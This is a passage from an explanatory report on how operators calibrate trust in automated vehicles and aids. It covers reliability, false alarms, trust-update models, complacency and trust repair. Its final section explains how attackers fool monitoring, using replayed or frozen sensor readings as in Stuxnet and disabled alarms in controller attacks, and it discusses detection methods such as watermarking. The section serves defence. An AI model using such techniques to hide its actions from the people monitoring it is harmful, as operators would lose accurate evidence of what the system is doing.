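Researchers call the uninformed participants' approach *system-wide trust*. The four aircraft were right 92.5% of the time on average, so a person who applied that figure to each one would overrate the faulty aircraft by 22.5 percentage points and underrate each of the others by 7.5. Shaw cites earlier work by Keller and Rice in which one unreliable aid lowered trust in others that worked similarly.

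In the experiments on automatic controllers mentioned earlier, the loss of trust did not spread. This may be because people could easily tell where a fault had occurred. In Shaw's experiment, by contrast, a participant who accepted a wrong label without looking and received no feedback had no way to discover the error.

Reported trust doesn't always rise and fall with reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), the automation became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. The 80 participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, either overall or in how they changed.

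### False alarms and misses

Two monitors with the same overall accuracy can affect an operator differently if one raises false alarms and the other misses faults. Dixon and colleagues found that misses mainly lower reliance, while false alarms lower both compliance and reliance.

A likely reason is that operators notice false alarms more than missed faults. A false alarm interrupts them to check something that turns out to be fine, whereas a missed fault triggers no alert, so they may never learn of it if it does no immediate harm. Operators can therefore trust a monitor that misses faults more than they should.

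Designers can often reduce missed faults by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the monitor's threshold. The monitor described earlier caught 90% of faults and raised a false alarm in 10% of fault-free intervals. Standard signal-detection theory, which treats readings with and without a fault as two overlapping bell curves, gives its performance at other thresholds. The figures below are for 1,000 intervals, ten of which have faults.

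| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 9.7 | 0.3 | 245 | 4% |
| **As before** | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| **High** | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26% |

The high threshold makes an alert three times as likely to be right, so the operator has more reason to comply. When the monitor is silent, there is still no fault more than 99% of the time. But the monitor misses three faults instead of one, which may be unacceptable if a missed fault could destroy the vehicle. No threshold makes both false alarms and missed faults rare. That would take a better sensor or a second source of information.

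Most of this evidence comes from studies of alarms and decision aids. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues noted that there was little evidence on false alarms from robots.

### Errors on easy tasks

People judge an error partly by whether they would have made it themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with an aid that helped participants detect targets. The aid missed easy-to-see targets for one group and hard-to-see targets for another. Participants whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they needed help most, and they performed worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms that were easy to recognize had much the same effect.

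This reaction would often make sense with a person, since someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't solve an equation. But an image classifier may fail on a simple picture for reasons unrelated to what people find hard, so its failure doesn't necessarily mean it will fail on pictures that people find harder.

A calculation shows how costly the mistake can be. Suppose an operator judges 50 easy images and 50 hard ones, and gets all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right without help. Two aids each make ten errors in the 100 images, one only on hard images and the other only on easy ones. If the operator ignores both aids on easy images and follows them on hard ones:

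- with the aid that errs on hard images, they get 50 + 40 = 90 right
- with the aid that errs on easy images, they get 50 + 50 = 100 right.

The aid whose errors look foolish is more useful than the other, because the operator can catch all of them. But if the operator decides from those errors that the aid is also useless on hard images, the operator will get only 80 images right.

### Transparency

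Transparency is how well an operator can understand what a system is doing and why. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (2025) divides it into explainability, legibility and predictability. A vehicle might be explainable if it gives its reason for leaving the road, legible if its movements show where it is heading, and predictable if the operator can tell that it will slow down at the next slope.

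People routinely give each other much of this information. Johnson (2016), in *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements*, compares a helicopter crew on a reconnaissance flight with an uncrewed aircraft that has no continuous link to its ship. If the crew are unsure what they saw, they can say so in their report, but an uncrewed aircraft can report uncertainty only if its designers build in that ability. Johnson argues that designers should work out what operators need to know before designing the system in detail. He separates functions that involve reasoning, such as recognising a ship in an image, from simpler ones such as reading a sensor or a database.

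Transparency is better judged by whether it helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice than by whether it increases trust, because understanding a poor system better should reduce trust in it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants with the less transparent display accepted 91% of the aid's correct advice but rejected only 72% of its wrong advice. A more transparent display made use of the aid more accurate, but information about the aid's confidence did not.

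*Transparent systems, opaque results* also found that confidence information did not increase trust. Participants who saw it rated their trust at 7.24 out of 10, compared with 8.10 for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 42 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Ingram tried another form of explanation in an image-classification task. Alongside confidence information, some participants saw a map of which parts of each picture had most influenced the classifier's decision. These participants reported understanding the classifier's decisions better, but the results for trust were inconclusive. Their reports don't prove that they understood the decisions better, and an explanation that is easy to follow can still be wrong.

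### Which factors are evidence

A factor is evidence of trustworthiness if it is more likely in a trustworthy system than in an untrustworthy one. A friendly voice, for example, is not evidence if a manufacturer could install it just as easily in either.

The same test applies to a confident tone. Suppose that 90% of a vehicle's reports are right, so the odds that any one report is right are 9 to 1. If the vehicle sounds certain in 95% of its right reports and 95% of its wrong ones, its certainty leaves the odds unchanged. If it sounds certain in 90% of its right reports but only 30% of its wrong ones, a certain report is more credible:

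9 × (0.90 / 0.30) = 27

The odds are now 27 to 1, so the report has about a 96% chance of being right. An operator needs a record of past reports to know which kind of vehicle they have, because reports from both kinds sound equally certain.

| Factor | Is it evidence of trustworthiness? |
|---|---|
| **Reliability** | Yes, for the same system in similar conditions |
| **False alarms and misses** | Yes, but false alarms bear mainly on alerts, and misses on silence |
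| **Errors on easy tasks** | Yes for easy tasks, but only weakly for hard ones |
| **Transparency** | Only if the information is accurate |
| **Confident tone** | Only if the system is right more often when it sounds confident |
| **Risk** | No, though it affects how much evidence the operator should want |
| **Workload** | No, though it limits how much evidence the operator can check |
| **Self-confidence** | No, it concerns the alternative to the automation |
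| **Disposition and mood** | No |
| **Appearance, name and role** | Usually not |

Factors that are not evidence of how well an automated aid works can still substantially affect operators' trust in it. In a 2011 experiment, Merritt used video clips to put people in a good or bad mood before they screened X-ray images with an automated aid. Happiness increased their trust in the aid and their liking for it throughout the task. Liking predicted how much they relied on the aid early in the task, and trust predicted it later.

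Appearance has a similar influence on trust. In the experiments that Hancock and colleagues combined, changing attributes such as a robot's appearance, personality or distance from the person altered trust by about half a standard deviation. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 286 consumers, in which how human-like a chatbot seemed had a correlation of 0.41 with trust based on feeling. These consumers may have had less reason than an operator to check what the chatbot told them.

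Simply calling automation a teammate can raise people's trust in it. Shaw had 60 people defend ships from missiles in a game, and told some that their partner was a teammate and others that it was a tool. Those told "teammate" gave higher ratings on six of ten measures, including trust, but did not perform better. In another experiment with 60 people, formal team-building exercises raised both trust and scores. The exercises included setting goals and clarifying roles, which could help people work together regardless of how they felt about their partner.

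Soldiers sometimes supply the label themselves. Hancock and colleagues describe a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts. The unit had good reason to trust the robot, which had an outstanding record of disposing of bombs. The name and medals resulted from that record but added no evidence to it, and they would have stayed the same if someone else had taken control of the robot. Hancock warned the National Academies workshop that people could use his group's findings to increase trust even in malevolent systems.

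## How experience changes trust

Operators learn how reliable a system is gradually. They see a vehicle complete one stage of a route, then stop for a shadow, and their trust may change a little each time. A single rating at the end misses these changes. If two operators both finish a shift with trust at 70 out of 100, one may have risen steadily from 50 while the other dropped suddenly from 95.

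### Trust from trial to trial

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray that used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater through 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

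Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In this model, a fault continues to affect trust for some time after the pump is working again, because each rating depends partly on the one before.

Two faults in 50 trials are too few to show how people respond to a system that fails regularly. Yang and colleagues therefore gave 75 people an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then completed 40 trials in which they had to pick out the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

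| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The other two combinations were too rare to analyse. To isolate the effect of the aid's performance, Yang and colleagues compared trials in which the participant's first and final answers were the same. In these trials, a failure by the aid lowered trust between 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as a success raised it.

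Failures can lower trust more than successes raise it even when people don't give failures too much weight. Suppose an operator's trust has settled at a steady level with an aid that is right 80% of the time. The aid succeeds four times for every failure, so trust can stay steady only if each failure lowers it four times as much as each success raises it. An operator who weighed all the evidence perfectly would show the same pattern. The ratio would be about 2.3 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, and 9 for one that was right 90%.

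However, the participants don't seem to have been perfect judges of evidence either, because the size of their adjustments did not differ significantly between the three levels of reliability. Their final trust did differ, averaging 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the less reliable aids failed more often.

### Outcome bias and contrast

Yang and colleagues also tested whether these adjustments showed *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Participants whose first answer was correct lost 5.0 points of trust when a wrong recommendation was followed by a wrong final answer, but only 3.7 points when their final answer was right. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. The corresponding difference after correct recommendations, 1.9 points against 1.6, was not significant.

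An operator who reacts like this may learn too little from near misses. If a vehicle twice reports a clear path when there is a rock ahead, but hits the rock only once, both reports are equally good evidence that its obstacle detection is faulty.

The experiment doesn't prove that the outcome caused the difference, because participants' choices determined which group a trial fell into. Those who ended up wrong had given up a correct answer to follow the aid. They may have trusted it more at that moment, so their trust could drop further.

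A *contrast effect* occurs when people judge something by comparing it with something else they have just seen. Here, participants compared the recommendation with their own first answer. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant's first answer had been wrong, but by only 1.2 if it had been right. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if the first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, although this difference was not statistically significant.

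Yang and colleagues treat both effects as irrational, but the second may be reasonable. A picture that the participant recognised unaided was probably one of the easier ones, so the aid's success on it was weaker evidence of skill. This argument is less convincing if different pictures are easy for the aid and the participant, as is often the case with machines and people.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals, *a* for good experience and *b* for bad. The totals start above zero to represent what the operator believed before using the system. They define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1, and the model's prediction of trust is the average of that distribution:

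trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, weight to *b*. For example, an operator's totals might both start at 2, with each success adding 1 to *a* and each failure adding 3 to *b*.

| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| **After 20 successes** | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| **After one failure** | 22 | 5 | 0.81 |
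| **After 33 more successes** | 55 | 5 | 0.92 |

Before the failure, *a* was eleven times *b*. The failure raised *b* to 5, so *a* has to reach 55 to restore the ratio. That takes 33 more successes, more than the operator had seen before the failure.

This effect comes partly from the larger weight and partly from the arithmetic. Even with equal weights of 1, a failure after the first 20 successes would lower trust by 0.037, while another success would raise it by only 0.003.

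Trust becomes more stable as the totals grow. After 200 successes, a failure would lower this operator's trust only from 0.99 to 0.98. The order of events doesn't affect where trust ends up. If the failure had come first, trust would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.29, but 20 successes would then have raised it to 0.81, the same level as when the failure came last. This is reasonable for a machine that stays the same, but if a software update has made the vehicle worse, the old successes will keep trust too high for a long time.

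With a constant reliability *r*, trust eventually settles at a level that depends only on *r* and the two weights. For a vehicle that succeeds 90% of the time, the weights in the example give:

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.75

With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.90. Unequal weights can hold it below that level however much experience the operator has. The gap doesn't prove that the operator trusts the vehicle too little, because a trust rating is not an estimate of probability.

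Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials with an imperfect threat detector. They fitted the weights to each person's first ten ratings, using the other participants' data as a guide, and updated them with one further rating every ten trials. The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model. Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' performance history, so the two older models lacked some of the information they were designed to use.

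The model assumes that the system's ability stays constant, that every result is either a success or a failure, and that the operator learns the result immediately. These assumptions suit a laboratory task, but an operator who cannot see the vehicle may not learn for hours that its position was wrong. An attacker who controls the vehicle's reports can also make failures look like successes.

### Beliefs that don't move

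In the Beta model, every event changes trust at least slightly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked something closely related to trust, people's belief that an AI system's next answer would be correct. The 240 participants used one simulated system for three tasks, with ten trials of each. The system was right 30% of the time in grammar checking, 60% in travel planning and 90% in questions about images.

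Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. These replies gave an estimate of how firmly each person held their initial belief, and so how far each result should move it. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. For example, a belief that should have risen from 60% to 66% would typically have risen to about 63%.

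That average combines very uneven changes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reports did not change after feedback. The reports that did change moved by close to the full expected step. Selecting only those reports makes people look more responsive than they are, so this does not show that they are nearly ideal learners who sometimes skip an update. Reports were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person had expected.

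A person's belief can change without their report changing. Someone whose belief has gone from 70% to 68% may not bother to move the slider, or may prefer round numbers. But people who never changed a report in 30 trials were no closer to the system's real accuracy at the end of a task than at the start, with an average error of about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for everyone else. The results they saw were no less surprising than those other people saw.

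Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A participant who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher than another participant's began the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues use a complete reset between tasks as the benchmark for rational behavior. This seems too strict, since a system's record on one task is often some evidence of its general quality. In this experiment that record was misleading because the system's accuracy was set separately for each task. An operator could make the same mistake by trusting a vehicle's new fault monitor because the vehicle has driven well for a month.

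### Different kinds of operator

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) looked for differences in how people's trust develops. In their experiment, 130 participants visited 100 simulated sites for ten seconds each. At each site, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle near the centre of the screen and reported whether a person appeared in any of four drone photographs. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start, and was right between 62% and 70% of the time. The photographs were on a separate display, so participants had to let the circle drift while they checked the detector's answer.

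Participants rated their trust after every site. Chung and Yang grouped them by their average trust and by how closely their ratings followed the Beta model. They found the same three types that Guo and Yang had described:

- 91 *Bayesian decision makers*, whose trust followed the model closely and was fairly high
- 25 *disbelievers*, whose trust stayed low
- 14 *oscillators*, whose trust swung widely in ways the model could not predict.

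The first name is slightly misleading, because it means only that the model fits these people well, not that they weighed the evidence properly. The model fitted the disbelievers' ratings almost as well, with an average weight of 6.48 for a failure and 0.43 for a success. Someone with those weights would need about fifteen successes to add as much to *a* as one failure adds to *b*.

The Bayesian decision makers gave successes a slightly larger average weight (2.21) than failures (1.88), which contradicts the usual claim that failures count for more. But a person with that group's average starting totals, 232 for successes and 128 for failures, would still lose about one and a half times as much trust from a first failure as they would gain from a first success. People can therefore react more strongly to failures without giving them extra weight.

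Identifying disbelievers and oscillators before they start work would be useful. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics and found significant differences between the groups in seven, including extraversion, neuroticism and expectations of automation. One or two such differences would be likely by chance alone. They used the seven characteristics to build a model that predicted people's types with 70% accuracy. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right 70% of the time, since 91 of the 130 participants were. The model correctly identified some people of the two rarer types, which that guess could not do, but the result is too weak a basis for assigning people to jobs.

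### Trust and monitoring

Operators need to monitor automation to confirm that they can trust it, but Muir and Moray found that they tend to monitor it less when they trust it more. When experience increases their trust, further experience therefore becomes a poorer basis for judging the automation.

How much harm this does depends on how operators treat the periods when they were not watching. Suppose a vehicle fails on 50 of every 1,000 stages, and that the operator sees a failure only by checking. If they count every unchecked stage as a success, the Beta model with weights of 1 and 3 gives these long-run levels of trust:

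| Stages checked | Failures seen per 1,000 stages | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 50 | 0.86 |
| **Half** | 25 | 0.93 |
| **One in five** | 10 | 0.97 |
| **One in twenty** | 2.5 | 0.99 |

The vehicle is the same in every row. An operator who started by checking everything might feel safe enough to check half, see fewer failures, and then check even less. If they counted only the stages they had checked at random, their trust would settle at 0.86 in every case, although it would take longer. Operators can keep their trust accurate without watching all the time, but only if they remember how little they have watched.

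Constant checking can also hurt performance. In Chung and Yang's experiment, disbelievers checked the photographs at 78% of the sites, against 51% for Bayesian decision makers. Their average score for detecting people was 14 points higher, which was not a significant difference, but their score for controlling the circle was 133 points lower. The groups may have differed in skill as well as trust, so extra checking may not explain the whole loss. Kox (2025) writes in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that unnecessary monitoring adds to workload and slows a team down, while blind trust leaves failures undetected.

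Better automation doesn't remove this conflict. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. An operator who sees one failure a year has little reason to keep watching every day and little practice in recognising failures.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* usually means monitoring automation less closely than one should. *Automation bias* is a tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information. It can lead to errors of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the aid raised no alert, or errors of commission, in which an operator follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

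Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove it, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. On this account, an operator may look at the right display and still miss a fault because they don't take in what it shows, so requiring them to look at it every minute would not be enough.

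The main dispute is over what counts as evidence of complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't prove that an operator was monitoring badly, because even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers first have to work out how often the operator should have looked.

A simple calculation supports their point. Suppose that checking a vehicle takes one minute from other work, that a check finds a fault once in 1,000 times, and that each fault caught saves 500 minutes of repairs. The average benefit of a check is half a minute:

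500 / 1,000 = 0.5

The operator is right not to check, yet when a fault does occur, an investigator may describe them as complacent. (The calculation would change if someone could choose to cause a fault when nobody was looking.)

In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel objected more broadly that "complacency" often just renames the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the only sign that an operator was complacent is that they missed the fault, complacency can't explain why they missed it. Kox gives the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car as an example of overtrust, because the backup operator was streaming a television show when the car hit a pedestrian. The operator was clearly not monitoring the road, but that alone doesn't show whether the cause was overtrust, boredom or disregard for the job.

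These objections are more about whether trust explains the behaviour than whether the behaviour occurs. Operators do miss failures in automation that usually works, and they sometimes follow wrong advice. To show that trust is the cause, an experiment has to measure trust, monitoring and results separately, and compare operators' monitoring with the monitoring the task required.

### Repairing trust after ordinary errors

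*Trust repair* is any act or experience meant to restore trust after a failure. A system's designers can have it apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better, or they can rely on good performance to restore trust. Repair is useful only if the system deserves more trust than the operator places in it. The vehicle in the first Beta example had succeeded on 20 of 21 stages when the operator's trust fell to 0.81, so some repair might have been justified. If the failure had revealed a serious defect, the fall would have made the operator's trust better calibrated.

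In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised and showed a sad face after failing at each of two tasks.

| | After success | After failure | After apology | Lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First task** | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| **Second task** | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Each apology restored less than half of the lost trust. This estimate compares ratings before and after the apology, so it doesn't measure how much trust would have returned if the robot had said nothing. Success in the second task brought trust almost back to its earlier peak, but after the second failure and apology, trust settled at 61.0, just below its level before participants had worked with the robot.

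*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox et al., 2021) tested how explanation and regret each affect trust after an agent fails. Participants carried out a mission in a game-like environment with an artificial teammate, which failed to warn them of an approaching enemy. The teammate then offered an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message included regret, and it recovered more when the message also included an explanation.

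This result is awkward for operators because an expression of regret usually lacks the evidence that an explanation can contain, and it doesn't make a vehicle less likely to get lost again. If the vehicle instead reports that tall buildings blocked its satellite signal, the operator learns where to doubt its position.

Explanations can also restore too much trust. Dzindolet and colleagues found in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) that people trusted and relied on an aid more when they knew why it might make mistakes, even when it did not deserve that trust. An explanation that makes the last failure seem understandable may do harm unless it also helps the operator predict the next one.

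Renewed good performance is the most informative kind of trust repair because it provides new evidence about the system, but it is slow and depends on the operator using the system again. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) found that when disturbances made a simulated plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control. Most kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. An operator who takes over steering for the rest of the month after a vehicle's error will not see the 33 successes that would restore their trust.

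Trust may also move back toward its earlier level without any new experience. In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues had 25 people supervise a simulated self-driving car in two sessions a week apart. The car stopped smoothly at some crossings and abruptly at others. Of the 17 people whose trust rose during the first session, 12 returned with less trust than they had left with, and six of the seven whose trust fell returned with more. The change during the first session and the change over the following week correlated at −0.57. Hunter and colleagues interpret this as people forgetting some of the trust or distrust they had gained.

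Random error in the ratings could explain much of this. The rating at the end of the first session is used to calculate both changes, with opposite signs. If someone rated their trust too high at that point, it would seem to rise during the session and fall during the week. Even if nobody's trust had changed, independent errors of equal size in the three ratings would produce an expected correlation of −0.5. Averaging twelve questions, as Hunter and colleagues did, reduces such errors, but showing how much people had forgotten would require a comparison group without the week's gap.

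Not every part of trust recovered in the same way. After the week, 92% of participants rated the car as at least as deceptive as before, and 80% rated it as at least as harmful. The change in deceptiveness ratings during the first session had almost no correlation with the change during the week (*r* = −0.09). An operator who thinks a vehicle has deceived them may therefore need more than time to trust it again, but an apology from the vehicle could be part of the deception if an intruder was responsible.

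## What compromise does to the operator's evidence

As the intrusion at the sister site illustrated, a long record of good driving doesn't show who controls a vehicle now. The reason lies in how operators confirm trust:

1. An operator confirms trust by inferring how the system will behave from how it has behaved.
2. The inference assumes that the same system is still acting, under the same control, and that its reports are honest.
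3. An attack can break either assumption.
4. A good record may therefore support a system's capability without supporting its present integrity.

### Testing the premises

Some operators base their trust on knowing how the route planner works and what the vehicle is for, and also on past behaviour. But they know the vehicle as its makers built it, so their knowledge doesn't cover an intruder's changes. It is also usually incomplete. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully.

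For the operator's purposes, a vehicle is still "the same system" as its tyres wear and its batteries age, as long as changes come slowly or affect its driving before they do serious harm. Wear usually meets that condition, but an attack may not, because the attacker decides what to change and when.

Intruders sometimes need to change very little to mislead operators. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with six other US agencies, describes attacks on the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and similar machinery. At one site, intruders loaded a program that kept the logic for later steps in the process but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. The agencies also found that the group had altered data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and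 alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning the operators. A controller in that state could keep adding to its record of ordinary work, and a disabled alarm looks the same as a working one that hasn't been triggered.

The assumption that reports are true matters most when the operator has no other view of the system. An operator who can see the vehicle through a window doesn't need it to report its position. An attacker also doesn't have to falsify every report. A false position may seem more believable if the battery and temperature readings are accurate and the operator has checked them before.

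The conclusion may overstate what the record shows. If the intruder was there from the start and invented the reports, 200 routes reported as successful don't even show that the vehicle can drive.

### What a normal reading is worth

A normal reading is evidence of integrity only if a compromised system would be less likely to produce it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder already controls the vehicle, and that an intact vehicle always reads normal. If the attack shows on half of all readings, a compromised vehicle has a 1 in 32 chance of giving five normal readings in a row. After five normal readings, the chance of compromise is about 0.03%:

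(0.01 × 0.5^5) / (0.01 × 0.5^5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0003

If the attacker replays normal readings, a compromised vehicle always shows normal readings, just as an intact one does. The chance of compromise therefore stays at 1% however many readings the operator sees.

| Normal readings seen | Attack shows on half of readings | Attack shows on one in ten | Attacker replays normal readings |
|---|---|---|---|
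| **0** | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **1** | 0.50% | 0.90% | 1% |
| **5** | 0.03% | 0.59% | 1% |
| **10** | 0.001% | 0.35% | 1% |
| **50** | Almost zero | 0.005% | 1% |

The first two columns of results were calculated as if each reading were a new chance to catch the attack, which is often not the case. For example, if an attack doesn't affect the motor temperature, taking more temperature readings won't help the operator detect it.

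Operators don't usually know what kind of attacker they might face. Suppose the chance of compromise starts at 1%, half of possible attackers would replay normal readings, and the other half's attacks would show on half of all readings. A long run of normal readings then lowers the chance of compromise to about 0.5% and no further, because it practically rules out the attackers whose attacks would show but provides no evidence against those who replay normal readings.

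The chance can also rise while the record improves. If an intruder who replays readings has a 1% chance of getting in each month, the chance of compromise after a year is about 11%:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.114

Even an intact vehicle gives an odd reading now and then. Suppose an intact vehicle gives normal readings 95% of the time and a replayed recording always does. Fifty normal readings in a row would raise the chance of compromise from 1% to about 12%, because an intact vehicle would rarely produce such a clean run. A careful attacker could avoid this by recording a period that included an odd reading or two.

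### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant separated uranium with the fast-spinning rotors of gas centrifuges, which were arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges often broke. When one was failing, a protection system closed the valves around it so that the rest could keep running. The system also released gas if the pressure rose too high.

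*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses the code of an early version of Stuxnet that took over the protection system's controllers. The malware placed itself between the sensors and the controller's legitimate program. When an attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop. Meanwhile, it raised the pressure in the centrifuges by closing valves so that gas could enter but not leave. It probably also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the exhaust valves stayed shut.

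The recording went to both the control room screens and the legitimate program, which kept running but no longer controlled anything. Software alarms would not have helped an operator who doubted the screens, because the alarms depended on the same false readings.

Langner (2011) published the finding about replayed data in November 2010, and the security company Symantec confirmed it the following February. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the recording as 21 snapshots taken one second apart. One stage of the attack could last about two hours, long enough for the recording to repeat some 340 times. Anyone who compared the readings over several minutes could in principle have seen the repetition.

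McDonald and colleagues also found that the code waited for the plant to settle before it attacked, which could take about 30 days. Among other conditions, either a single cascade had to run for more than 35 days or all the cascades had to run for a combined total of more than 297 days. The attack therefore depended on a month of steady running, which an operator would reasonably take as confirmation that the plant was working properly.

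A later version changed the speed of the rotors instead. It suspended the legitimate program, which then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory, so any display that read this memory would have shown the speeds from just before the attack. Schneier (2011), in *More Stuxnet News*, carried the popular account, in which the software played recorded readings to the operators while the centrifuges spun out of control. Langner calls this account the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, because only the earlier pressure attack replayed readings.

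Those frozen values, unlike a frozen dot on a map, would have looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. An attacker may not need a recording to fake a reading that should never change.

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes Stuxnet's replay as an attack on the operators' trust in their displays. This fairly describes the design, but we can't tell from the code what anyone at Natanz saw or believed. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and McDonald and colleagues consider it unclear whether the early version succeeded. So although Stuxnet is good evidence that attackers have built such a system, it is weak evidence of how operators respond to one.

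### The traces an attack leaves

One reply to the argument is that most attacks leave some trace. An attack that damages machinery has to change something physical, and someone may notice even if the displays look normal.

Stuxnet left several traces. The speed attack slowed at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped them up again. Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall. Some infected monitoring computers also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have existed. Staff in a properly equipped laboratory could not have missed this traffic, but Langner isn't sure that the plant used that monitoring software.

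There were also signs of physical damage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades. But centrifuges of this type also broke in normal use, at rates of up to 10% a year. When the protection system shut off a centrifuge, the plant's screens showed it as a grey dot, and Langner notes that these dots were not unusual there.

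Ordinary failures could hide an attack. One controller in the protection system could serve six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. If 10% of them failed each year, about eight would fail in an average month. An attack that broke five more would bring that month's total to 13. If ordinary failures are independent, about one month in fourteen would have 13 or more without any attack. Staff might therefore see all 13 failures and still have little reason to suspect an attack.

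Software doesn't necessarily detect replayed readings better than an operator does. A common detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. *Chaotic Masking Protocol for Secure Communication and Attack Detection in Remote Estimation* (2024) proves that this method fails against replay in a linear system in a steady state. The old readings match the steady state that the model predicts, so the difference is zero whatever the attacker does to the plant. Stuxnet's early version waited for a steady state, although a real enrichment plant differs from the idealised system in the proof.

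*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that simplicity is one of the main attractions of replay attacks, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the system. Stuxnet's designers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz to damage the centrifuges, but they could have recorded the readings and played them back with much less.

A controller can make replay easier to detect by adding small random changes to its commands and checking that the readings respond to them, a technique called *dynamic watermarking*. An old recording shows the response to earlier changes, not the current ones. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) proves that, in a linear system, any replay that alters the readings will escape such tests only a finite number of times. This strongly supports the view that attacks leave traces,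 but a finite number can still be large, so the attacker may do the damage before a test detects the replay.

Time stamps are a simpler safeguard. *On the performance analysis of resilient networked control systems under replay attacks* (2013) cites Stuxnet as an example of a replay attack and states that a time stamp on each command makes such attacks easy to detect. This works against an attacker who repeats old messages on a network. At Natanz, however, Stuxnet replaced the readings inside the controller. If the controller had added the time stamps afterwards, it would have put the current time on old data.

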